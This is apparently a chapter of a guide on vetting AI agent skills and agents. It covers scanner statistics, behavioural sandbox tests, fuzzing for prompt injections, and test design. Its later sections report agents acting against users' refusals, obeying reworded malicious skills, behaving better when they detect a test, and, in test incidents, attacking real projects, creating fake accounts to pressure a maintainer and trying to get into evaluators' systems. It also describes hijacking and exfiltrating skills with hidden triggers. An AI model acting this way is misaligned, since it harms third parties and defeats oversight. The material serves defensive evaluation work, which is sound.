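A scanner can check skills in stages. *Agent Skills in the Wild* describes one that first applies deliberately broad pattern rules and other automatic filters, then has an AI model review whatever they flag. Two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and found a security weakness in 63. On this set, the pattern rules alone caught 91.2% of the vulnerable skills, and 71.4% of their flags were correct. Adding the AI review raised the share of correct flags to 86.7%, but the model also dismissed some real problems, so the scanner caught only 82.5% of the vulnerable skills.

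### How rarely the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared all three kinds of scan on ClawHub's 67,453 current skills. The table shows how many skills each scanner flagged, grouped by the registry's final verdict. Several scanners can flag the same skill, so the scanner columns overlap.

| Registry's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Code patterns | SkillSpector | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
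| Clean | 41,743 | 1,847 | 1,355 | 13,633 | 26,470 |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 3,228 | 3,053 | 19,209 | 5,333 |
| Malicious | 206 | 150 | 26 | 14 | 50 |
| Total | 67,453 | 5,225 | 4,434 | 32,856 | 31,853 |

More than half of the skills (35,600) had at least one flag, but the scanners seldom flagged the same ones. Of these skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, usually SkillSpector. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry. Even the two scanners that overlapped most both flagged only 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, no pair scored above 0.082.

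The disagreement reflects what each scanner examines. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the suspicious skills but only 6.8% of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 12.7% of the suspicious skills and 72.8% of the malicious ones. Koc and colleagues explain that malware is found in bundled code, which antivirus engines read, whereas most skills rated suspicious have excessive access or poor disclosure, which SkillSpector looks for. They conclude that a registry shouldn't rely on any single scanner to decide what to block.

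Some cases show how a flag and a verdict can reasonably differ. SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, but the registry called it clean because the skill openly explains what it does. The registry rated a controller for Roku devices suspicious, even though it came from a known OpenClaw maintainer, because it could also take commands through Telegram without clear limits on who could send them. The registry judged another skill malicious because it promoted ways for automated browsers to get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection, which might cause trouble for websites without harming the person who installs the skill.

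The verdicts are a weak standard for judging the scanners. They come from ClawScan, the registry's automated review, in which an AI model (GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of skills) assesses each skill using the scanners' results and the skill's origin and moderation history. VirusTotal may therefore appear to do well on malicious skills partly because ClawScan relied on its results. SkillSpector also uses an AI model, so it may agree with ClawScan on suspicious skills because both models make the same mistakes. ClawScan classified 50 skills as malicious based on the other evidence, though no scanner had flagged them. Any malicious skill that ClawScan missed appears in the table as clean or suspicious.

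Koc and colleagues acknowledge these limits and don't offer their figures as an estimate of how many skills are malicious. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, so they have an interest in presenting the disagreement between scanners as a natural result of their doing different jobs, but some of it could be error.

Scanners disagree on other registries too. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. Marketplace scanners flagged between 3.79% and 41.93% of the skills they checked. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

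The study also found that VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had checked by March 2026. In Koc and colleagues' snapshot from 31 May, the figure was about 8%. The mix of skills, the scanner or the way the registry reported its results may have changed, so a flag rate from one month is a poor guide to the same scanner's rate months later.

### What a flag means when malicious skills are rare

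If VirusTotal flags the analyst's PDF skill, the chance that the skill is malicious is about 2.9%, based on the table. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the malicious skills on ClawHub, but the analyst can't use that figure as the probability that a flagged skill is malicious.

The difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of all items that are malicious before any test is applied. ClawHub's verdicts put it at 206 in 67,453, or 0.31%. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206 skills, but it also flagged 5,075 of the other 67,247. The malicious skills therefore made up only 150 of its 5,225 flags. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

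P(malicious, given a flag) = P(flag, given malicious) × P(malicious) ÷ P(flag) = 0.728 × 0.0031 ÷ 0.0775 ≈ 0.029

The same calculation works for the other scanners.

| What the firm knows about the skill | Skills in this position | Judged malicious | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% |
| VirusTotal flagged it | 5,225 | 150 | 2.9% |
| The code patterns flagged it | 4,434 | 26 | 0.59% |
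| SkillSpector flagged it | 32,856 | 14 | 0.04% |
| At least one scanner flagged it | 35,600 | 156 | 0.44% |
| No scanner flagged it | 31,853 | 50 | 0.16% |

The firm learns very little from knowing only that some scanner raised a flag, because the chance of a malicious verdict rises from 0.31% to just 0.44%. A clean result from all three roughly halves the chance. A skill that SkillSpector flags is less likely than average to have a malicious verdict. Its warnings still have some value, since they mostly concern careless or overpowered skills, which can also do harm.

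A 2.9% chance that a free skill is malicious is still a good reason to refuse it, since the analyst can probably find another way to extract her tables. A SkillSpector flag can't justify refusal in the same way, because nearly half of all skills have one. The firm would do better to treat SkillSpector's warnings as a list of questions for whoever reads the files.

A registry has to read many more flagged skills than the firm does. At an assumed 15 minutes each, ClawHub's 35,600 flagged skills would take 8,900 hours, or about five and a half years for one person working 35 hours a week for 46 weeks a year. Fifteen minutes is optimistic, because the two researchers who labelled skills for *Agent Skills in the Wild* took 15 to 30 minutes on each. The registry could save most of this time by reading only the skills that certain scanners flag.

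| Skills to read | Number | Hours | Malicious skills among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that VirusTotal flagged | 5,225 | 1,306 | 150 |
| Those that VirusTotal or the code patterns flagged | 9,073 | 2,268 | 154 |
| Those that any scanner flagged | 35,600 | 8,900 | 156 |
| Every skill | 67,453 | 16,863 | 206 |

Adding SkillSpector's flags to the other two would add about 6,600 hours of reading and find two more malicious skills. This comparison favours VirusTotal, because its results helped to produce the verdicts. It also leaves out the 25,504 suspicious skills, many of which only SkillSpector flagged. A registry that wanted to find careless skills as well as malware would have to do much more of the reading.

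### Tests with known answers

Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers marked a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should review. An AI-based scanner had caught 61% of such skills, VirusTotal 25% and the code patterns 22%. About 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged still deserved review.

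The AI scanner does best here and VirusTotal does poorly, the reverse of their order on ClawHub's malicious verdicts. This is probably mainly because the reviewers were looking for other problems as well as malice. The percentages are also less certain than they look, because the researchers could use only skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy from March. That left 276 to sample from, and the rates apply only to that group.

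Other researchers have tested scanners on skills already labelled as malicious or harmless. Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner had very different results in three of these tests, reported in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

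| Test | How the researchers used the scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Any alert counted | 91% | 55% |
| Wu and colleagues | Only its behavioural analysis | 35% | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | Only high or critical alerts, on the main instruction file | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The collections of skills also differed, so the settings don't account for all of the difference. But a scanner that counts every alert will generally catch more malicious skills and raise more false alarms than one that counts only serious alerts. A vendor could truthfully advertise either the 91% or the 1.1%. The firm should ask for both rates from the same test, and for the settings that produced them.

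Test collections also contain a much higher share of malicious skills than a registry does. In the first test, 80 of the 140 skills were malicious, and the scanner caught 73 of them while flagging 33 of the 60 harmless ones, so about 69% of its flags were correct. If it performed equally well on a registry with ClawHub's share of malicious skills, only about 0.5% of its flags would be correct.

Adding an AI model to a scanner doesn't always help. When Truong-Le and colleagues turned on the Cisco scanner's optional AI analysis, using a small model, Qwen3:8B, the scanner caught 68 of the malicious skills instead of 73 and flagged 40 of the harmless ones instead of 33. The AI review in *Agent Skills in the Wild* used a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reduced false alarms. Readers therefore learn little from a product description that mentions AI analysis unless it also includes the model's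 name and test results.

The number of alerts is a poor guide as well. Truong-Le and colleagues also ran thousands of general malware rules with a tool called YARA, which produced an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one. If the PDF skill produces 50 alerts, the analyst shouldn't assume it is worse than a skill with ten.

A scanner can do well on a test because its developers built it with similar examples. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words in skills from some sources, then tested them on skills from other sources. The best one still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 9.4% when training and test skills came from the same sources. It had apparently learned to treat unfamiliar writing as dangerous. In the same test, SkillSpector caught none of the 839 malicious skills, but the researchers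 had turned off its AI model and given it only the instruction text, so this result is weak evidence about the version ClawHub uses.

Snyk's researchers report much better results for their own scanner. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) write that the scanner's most serious checks each caught 90% to 100% of a set of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on another registry, skills.sh. But the researchers built the malicious set by manually reviewing skills that the scanner had already flagged, so the test can't show how many malicious skills it misses. The popular skills were also an easy comparison, because most skills, including the PDF skill, are obscure.

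### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

Wu and colleagues, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, start by asking whether a skill's code and instructions do what the skill declares, which is a narrower question than whether it is malicious. They describe both the declared and the actual behavior using the same 29 capabilities, such as reading a file or opening a network connection, so a program can compare the two item by item.

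As before, let *D* be the set of capabilities that a skill declares, and let *B* be the set that its code and instructions use. The skill's undeclared capabilities are *B* minus *D*, and those it declares but never uses are *D* minus *B*. The researchers' software finds *D* by reading the skill's description and other declarations. It finds *B* by analysing the code and having an AI model read the instructions, and it keeps only the claims that the model supports with a quotation from the files.

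The researchers applied this to 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found 250,706 mismatches. Of these, 135,187 were undeclared capabilities, which are usually more worrying than the other kinds. The rest included permissions that developers had probably copied from a template. The researchers grouped most of the mismatches by similarity, and 80.0% of skills had at least one grouped mismatch. Including ungrouped mismatches would raise the share to 91.0%.

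The researchers then classified 163,754 mismatches by probable cause, attributing 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. The first figure includes 8,004 mismatches whose cause was unclear, but leaving those out lowers it only to 80.1%. A larger doubt is that fixed rules and an AI model assigned all the causes, and people did not check the judgements about intent the way they checked a sample of the capability findings.

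The PDF skill shows why mismatches are so common. Its description states its purpose, extracting tables from PDF files, and when to use it. Suppose `extract.py` also contacts the author's website to check for a newer version, which the description doesn't mention. The last column gives the share of each type of undeclared capability that Wu and colleagues classed as hostile.

| Capability | Declared? | Used? | Hostile share when undeclared |
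|---|---|---|---|
| Read the PDF | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Save spreadsheets | No | Yes | 10% (all file access) |
| Run a program | No | Yes | 12% |
| Connect to the internet | No | Yes | 37% |

Two of the skill's three mismatches are obviously part of its job, since it can't produce spreadsheets without saving files and its instructions tell the agent to run the script. The author could fix both by adding a sentence to the description. The third, the internet connection, deserves a closer look because the skill could extract tables without it. The 37% is a share of mismatches, and one malicious skill can produce many of them, so it isn't the chance that the PDF skill is malicious.

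A person has to read the line of code to settle the question, because the software can trace data from a file to a network connection but doesn't record the destination. Sending a version number to the author therefore looks much like sending it to anyone else. The firm can delete the line and keep the skill if the script sends only its version number, but it should refuse the skill if the script sends the PDF, even if the author turns out to have a good explanation.

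Some mismatches are much more alarming than this one. Wu and colleagues classed 56% of undeclared uses of credentials as hostile, along with 96% of undeclared instructions that try to control the agent. One skill described as a messaging tool included instructions for the agent to use it for every question from the user. It then passed each conversation through a background script.

The method can also detect malicious skills if an AI model is given the comparison along with the files. On a test of 906 skills, it caught 92.8% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the rest, but the researchers had generated most of the malicious skills themselves. It caught only 28 (64%) of the 44 that came from real registries, though that was twice as many as the same AI model caught from the files alone. If the method caught 64% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the others on a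 registry with ClawHub's base rate, about 8% of its flags would be correct. That is nearly three times the figure for VirusTotal, although the two come from different data.

Holzbauer and colleagues took a sample of skills that two scanners had both rated as risky, and had an AI model check whether each one fitted the code and documents in its GitHub repository. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers independently examined 18 of the repositories and judged all of them harmless.

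This suggests that many flags are false alarms, but the 0.52% is a share of cases scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. The check also read only part of each repository, and the researchers acknowledge that a careful attacker could build a convincing project around a bad skill. Fake repositories like the ones Apiiro found might pass. The comparison is most useful to the firm for explaining a particular flag. If the repository's documents describe the version check, the author at least didn't hide it.

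### Why estimates of bad skills differ so much

The base-rate example used 0.31%, but published estimates run from about 0.2% to over 25%, mainly because the studies counted different things. ESET (2026) counted malicious and suspicious skills separately in several popular repositories. Two early audits of ClawHub, Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) and one by the security company Bitdefender, gave much higher figures. Bitdefender put the malicious share at about 17% in the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks.

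| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Skills that researchers confirmed as malicious by running them | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| Koc and colleagues | Skills with an automated verdict of malicious | 206 of 67,453 (0.31%) |
| ESET | Skills that the company classed as malicious | Over 3,000 of 900,000 (0.3%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skills that reviewers confirmed as malicious by hand | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
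| ESET | Skills that the company classed as suspicious | 25,000 of 900,000 (2.8%) |
| Koi, February update | Skills that the company identified as malicious | 824 of about 10,700 (7.7%) |
| Wu and colleagues | Skills that a classifier predicted to be malicious | 4,397 of 49,943 (8.8%) |
| Koi, first audit | Skills that the company identified as malicious | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skills with at least one critical warning | 534 of 3,984 (13.4%) |
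| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | Skills with at least one security weakness | 26.1% of 31,132 |

The highest figure, from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, includes careless skills as well as malicious ones. It counts any skill with at least one of 14 weaknesses, from code that collects passwords to reliance on other software without specifying which version. That last weakness was the most common in a sample that the researchers sorted by type. The figure also includes tools for testing security, which are dangerous by design. The researchers say 5.2% of skills have patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent. That is a fifth of the highest figure, and it still depends on automatic classification.

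The figures also depend on how much proof each study required. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' two figures come from the same 3,984 skills. The 13.4% covers the 534 skills that received a critical warning from the scanner, and the 1.9% covers the 76 skills that a person confirmed were malicious. The reviewers didn't have time to check every flagged skill, so the true number was probably higher than 76, but some of the 534 warnings were probably false alarms. Running a skill to confirm that it is malicious is a stricter standard still, and it would miss any malicious skill that did nothing suspicious during the test.

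Timing explains part of the difference. ClawHub was small when attackers flooded it in early 2026, so a few hundred malicious skills made up a large share of the total. Koi had identified 824 by 16 February, while ClawHub's verdicts at the end of May included only 206 among more than six times as many skills. Koc and colleagues counted only skills that were still public, which excluded any the registry had removed. Tens of thousands of new skills had also reduced the remaining malicious skills' share of the total. *Agent Skills in the Wild* left out 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, and warns that malicious ones may have been common among them.

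Copies can raise or lower the figures. Snyk's researchers counted a malicious skill again if someone republished it under a new name. Deleting exact copies lowers the count of malicious skills, but it also removes harmless duplicates from the total. For someone choosing from search results, each malicious copy is another chance to pick a bad skill.

The right figure for the PDF skill depends on its registry. ClawHub's 0.31% seems a reasonable starting point if the registry scans its listings and removes bad ones. Something nearer Koi's 7.7% would be safer if the registry is new and in the middle of a wave of attacks. Koi's February update also listed PDF tools among the new types of malicious skill, though it didn't give the share of PDF tools that were bad.

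The chance that a flagged skill is malicious depends heavily on which base rate applies. If VirusTotal were equally accurate in both settings, that chance would be 2.9% at the lower base rate and about 45% at the higher one. At the higher rate, even a skill that it didn't flag would have about a 2.4% chance of being malicious, almost the same as a flagged skill at the lower rate. Since the firm can't be sure which rate applies, it shouldn't accept the PDF skill on a clean scan alone. Someone should spend half an hour reading SKILL.md and `extract.py`, starting with the line that connects to the internet.

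## Running it in a test environment

Someone who reads `extract.py` can see that the PDF skill connects to the internet, but may not be able to tell what the script will send or download. The firm can find out with a behavioural test, which involves running an agent or skill in an isolated environment and recording what it does. The test can detect theft by a skill only if it happens during the test.

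### How to run a behavioural test

The firm could test the PDF skill in about two hours:

1. Create a temporary computer, such as a virtual machine, with no link to the firm's network and none of its data. Send its internet traffic through a gateway that logs every connection and blocks those the test doesn't need.
2. Plant false credentials, such as an invented password file and keys that open nothing, along with a made-up payroll. A PDF tool has no reason to open any of them, and one that sends them out is stealing.
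3. Start recording before installing the skill. The record should cover the files it opens or changes, the programs it starts, its network traffic and the agent's tool calls.
4. Have an agent load the skill and do the analyst's usual work on a range of published reports, including a few awkward ones, such as scans and files with passwords.
5. Repeat each task several times, in new sessions and with the computer's clock set to different dates.
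6. Have a person compare the record with the skill's description, then delete the temporary computer.

Suppose the record shows one connection to the author's website in every run. An ordinary network log shows the address and the amount of data but not the content, because most connections are encrypted. The amount may be enough to work out what was sent. A version check needs only a few hundred characters, so a script that sends two megabytes after opening a two-megabyte report is probably sending the report. To read the content, the firm would have to set up the gateway to decrypt the traffic.

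### A test of 4,287 skills

Liu and colleagues first scanned their collection of 98,380 skills for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or instructions hidden in comments. They then ran each of the 4,287 flagged skills in its own container, a lightweight isolated environment, with fake keys inside. They started each skill through its documented commands and with AI-written inputs covering typical, unusual and hostile uses. Each skill ran three to five times, with a limit of 60 seconds.

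In 762 cases, the recordings contained at least one warning sign, such as a skill sending the fake keys to an outside address, contacting an undocumented website, unpacking hidden code or unexpectedly using administrator rights. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and counted a skill as malicious only if both judged this at least probable. They confirmed 157, about one in five. Most of the others were legitimate tools whose normal behavior looks suspicious, such as password managers and programs for testing security.

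The two reviewers agreed 94.5% of the time, and their agreement scored 0.89 out of 1 after correcting for chance. They disagreed on nine skills, which is about 1% of 762 rather than 5.5%, so the 94.5% may refer to a smaller group. They settled all nine with further evidence, such as recordings of a skill sending credentials.

The malicious skills mostly fell into two types. There were 110 "Data Thieves," which download and run outside programs and often collect passwords and keys, and 16 "Agent Hijackers," whose instructions override the agent's safety rules or the user's wishes. Eight skills combined both methods. One email skill told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of any message with several recipients, without asking or telling the user. A tester who sent messages to only one person might have seen nothing wrong.

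A single actor made 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). The actor presented each one as a different brand's product, but all 85 contained the same 26 lines, including an assurance that the user's credentials "are never transmitted". Nearly all of them collected credentials and ran outside programs, so the large number of Data Thieves mostly reflects one campaign.

After Liu and colleagues reported the 157 skills, the registries removed 147 (93.6%) within 30 days. The registries were acting on that report, so the removals are weaker evidence for the verdicts than the independent confirmation the researchers take them to be. Removal also doesn't protect people who have already installed a skill.

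### What the test could have missed

The researchers ran only about 150 of the 94,093 skills that the scan had not flagged, and used those as harmless examples when measuring the method's accuracy. The count of 157 malicious skills therefore includes only those that matched a known pattern and misbehaved within a minute, and the true number could be much higher.

To see what the time limit had hidden, two researchers read 413 of the 4,130 skills that the scan had flagged but the test had not confirmed. They classed 93.2% as containing dormant triggers, which are conditions that the test had not met. Some waited 24 hours, and others ran only on a computer with a name typical of a working company server. Another 1.9% were attacks that stored something in one session and used it in a later one. The remaining 4.9% were legitimate security tools.

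If every skill with a dormant trigger were malicious, the total number of malicious skills would be about 4,000 instead of 157. That seems unlikely, because it would mean that nearly everything the scan flagged was malicious, and most of the 605 skills that raised a false alarm in the test turned out to be legitimate tools. The researchers describe the dormant skills only as potential threats.

They also report that 99.6% of the skills their method identifies as malicious are malicious. The malicious examples in that evaluation came from the 157 skills the same method had already confirmed, so the figure can't show how many malicious skills the method misses.

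### Testing a whole agent

The invoice agent runs on the vendor's servers, so the firm can't put it in a container, but the firm can connect it to a separate mailbox and a copy of the accounts system filled with invented suppliers. The firm then sends invoices and compares the resulting entries with the correct ones. It should also compare the whole system before and after each run, because an agent can enter an invoice perfectly and also change a supplier's bank details.

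A conventional program will normally handle the same invoice the same way each time, but an agent may not, because a model usually chooses each token partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different series of tool calls. If the agent mishandles a particular invoice one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and ten runs still have about a 35% chance.

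The agent's behaviour also depends on everything it reads, including earlier emails and notes on a supplier's record, so the firm should vary its tests as well as repeat them. The tests should include credit notes, duplicate invoices, foreign currencies, a supplier that has changed its name, and hostile invoices like the false Hartley Paper one. The firm should record the results for each group separately, because an agent can score well on average and still obey every hidden instruction.

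### Searching for failures automatically

People soon run out of ideas for test cases, so researchers have adapted fuzzing, in which software generates and runs many inputs and keeps varying the most promising ones. In *No Attack Required*, Li and colleagues used fuzzing to find the 120 skills that broke their own safety rules in response to ordinary requests.

Their software turns each rule into a forbidden path with a starting point, an end point and a gate. For a rule that the invoice agent must not change bank details without a clerk's approval, the starting point is an incoming email, the end point is the change, and the gate is the approval. A run breaks the rule if a chain of steps leads from the email to the change without passing through the approval. The software also scores near misses:

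| What happened in the run | Score |
|---|---|
| No email entered the run | 0 |
| The agent read an email but changed no bank details | 1/3 |
| It changed the details after a clerk approved | 2/3 |
| It changed the details without approval | 1 |

An AI model then rewrites the request in ways that might raise the score. It might add urgency, claim that someone else has already agreed, or replace "delete" with "take care of". The software tracks which kinds of rewriting have worked and uses those more often. When fixed templates replaced the AI model's rewriting, the software found faults in 8 of 50 skills instead of 17.

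Testing took an average of 11 minutes per skill. In one case, an agent using an office skill showed the user a summary of an email and asked for confirmation. The user refused, but the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had agreed earlier by supplying the details. For 46 of the 120 skills, another AI model had rated every safety rule as well written, so a careful reading would probably have missed many of these faults.

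The results have some weaknesses. The software ran each request three times and merged the records, so a reported violation could combine steps from different runs. An AI model also labelled the steps. The researchers reported previously unknown violations in 26 skills, and the maintainers or the registry had confirmed three by the time the paper was submitted.

Zhang and colleagues built VeriGrey to search for prompt injections instead. It records which tools an agent calls and in what order, and keeps any injected text that leads to a new sequence, even if the attack fails. An AI model then rewrites the text so that the attacker's task looks like a necessary part of the user's. A bare instruction to read a secret file may arouse suspicion, but the agent is more likely to comply if the text says the file is needed to fix the bug the user reported.

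On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals against an agent using GPT-4.1. A simpler search that rewrote attacks without VeriGrey's two methods achieved 37.7%. These figures count goals achieved at least once in up to 100 runs, so they aren't success rates per attempt. The models are old, but the comparison between the searches is still useful, particularly when the agent has a defence. The next table covers about a third of the tasks.

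| Defence | Goals achieved by the simpler search | Goals achieved by VeriGrey | User tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 17.4% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Mark tool output and tell the model to ignore instructions in it | 36.4% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Stop when a classifier detects an injection | 5.2% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
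| Allow only the tools the task needs | 12.8% | 17.4% | 81.7% |

Limiting the agent's tools did best against VeriGrey without making the agent much less useful. A vendor that tested the first defence with the simpler search would conclude that it stopped more than half of the attacks, but it stopped hardly any of VeriGrey's. When a vendor offers test results, the firm should therefore ask whether the testers adapted their attacks to the product.

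VeriGrey also showed that an agent that ignores a malicious skill in one test may follow a reworded version. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenClaw ten malicious skills from ClawHub, and with each of three models it followed the malicious instructions in only one. After VeriGrey rewrote the skills, using up to 20 runs for each, the agent followed ten with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. In one case, it was enough to add a sentence saying that no manual intervention was needed. The agent recognised a likely attack but kept running commands, eventually including the attacker's.

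A malicious skill can therefore look clean in a behavioural test because the agent refused to obey it in that run. If the analyst's agent refuses to follow a line in SKILL.md, the firm should reject the skill even though nothing bad happened. The firm would have to read the agent's messages to notice the refusal, because the recordings of files and network traffic wouldn't show it.

### How much a clean trial proves

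Suppose the invoice agent handles 300 test invoices without a single error. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean trial at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent that failed more often than that would fail at least once in 300 runs more than 95% of the time.

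A rate of 1% sounds low, but an agent handles many invoices.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Failures a month at 500 invoices | Failures a month at 2,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Up to 48 | Up to 190 |
| 100 | 3.0% | Up to 15 | Up to 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | Up to 5 | Up to 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 0.5 | Up to 2 |

At the firm's 500 invoices a month, a clean trial of 300 is consistent with as many as five failures a month. A company with 2,000 invoices a month could have as many as 20. These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. The firm would need about 1,500 clean runs to lower its limit to one failure a month. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

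Independent test runs are hard to achieve. If the firm sends the same 30 invoices ten times each, it has 300 runs but only 30 different invoices. If the agent fails mainly on particular layouts, the real bound is closer to 9.5%. A random selection from last year's invoices would be better than a set made up for the test.

The same formula suggests how many malicious skills Liu and colleagues might have missed. If they had picked 150 of the unflagged skills at random and found them all harmless, up to 2% of the unflagged skills could still have been malicious. That is about 1,900 skills, or 12 times as many as they confirmed. Their actual evidence is slightly weaker, because they replaced 12 skills they disagreed on.

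### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trial. Let *q* be the share of invoices that contain some trigger, *p*₀ the failure rate without it and *p*₁ the failure rate with it. The overall failure rate is then:

(1 − *q*)*p*₀ + *qp*₁

If no test invoice contains the trigger, a clean trial puts an upper limit on *p*₀ but gives no information about *p*₁, which could be 100%. The trigger need not be malicious. If the agent always mishandles invoices from suppliers that have changed their names, and one invoice in 1,000 comes from such a supplier, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none. In live use, the firm would encounter the problem about once every two months.

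The calculation is worse when there is an attacker, who can decide how often the trigger appears. Someone who finds a sentence that the agent always obeys can send it on the first day. A malicious author can also choose a trigger that no tester would think of. Liu and colleagues found a skill that downloaded a second program only if the skill had full administrator rights, the computer's name looked like a working company server's, and the time was outside office hours. Two other skills stayed inactive until they received a codeword.

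Testing for longer, using later dates and making the test computer look well used will set off some hidden triggers. For the PDF skill, reading the code is more reliable, because a condition such as "if the date is after 1 March" is visible in the file even if it hasn't been met yet. The firm can't read the invoice agent's code, so no number of clean runs can rule out a hidden trigger in it.

### Models that recognise a test

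The test itself can act as a trigger, because a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, even if nobody designed it to.

There is some evidence that agents behave better when they know they are being tested. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs of a task, but in 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If the difference held for other tasks, a trial that the model recognised as a test could understate its cheating by a factor of nearly five.

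Anthropic looks for signs in its models' internal activity that they are aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found this awareness affected a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema notes that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

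Outsiders may find it increasingly hard to notice such changes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitors commonly read the text in which a model reasons about its next step. That text might include a remark that the situation looks like a test, but a customer of a hosted agent may never see it.

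The firm can at least avoid obvious clues by copying last year's invoices and changing the names and bank details, rather than inventing one for £1.00 from "Test Supplier Ltd". It could also use peralice's method and run the same invoices with and without a line announcing a test. A large difference in the results would be a warning, but finding none would prove little, because the model might have recognised the test both times.

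A model's belief that it is in a test doesn't excuse bad behaviour there. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies, and advises testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. If the invoice agent pays a false supplier during its trial, the firm should treat that as a failure whatever explanation the agent gives.

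### Test environments that aren't isolated

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated a test that went wrong at AISI itself. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unapproved actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

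In other cases, the testers believed the test environment had no internet connection. Anthropic reported in September that Claude models, also without their cybersecurity safeguards, took part in exercises after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, counts four incidents in which the models broke into other organisations' systems, and traces them all to a mistake by one outside testing partner.

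A model can act outside a test environment even when the test contains nothing to attack. AISI describes a cybersecurity exercise that someone had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

An invoice agent is much less likely than a hacking model to attack anyone, but a firm can easily make similar mistakes when setting up a trial. A copy of the accounts system may still hold suppliers' real email addresses, so a test query would go to the real Hartley Paper. It may also have a working link to the bank. The firm should replace every address and account number with its own, remove the link, and then check that the test computer is isolated by trying to reach an outside website and an internal server from it. Both attempts should fail unless the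 test needs that connection.

After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes AISI made before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. On a smaller scale, the firm can have someone watch the first runs, ready to cancel the agent's access tokens.

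However, isolating a test makes it less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. A closed environment prevents harm, but it also gives the model a clue that it is in a test and stops a skill from downloading what it normally would.

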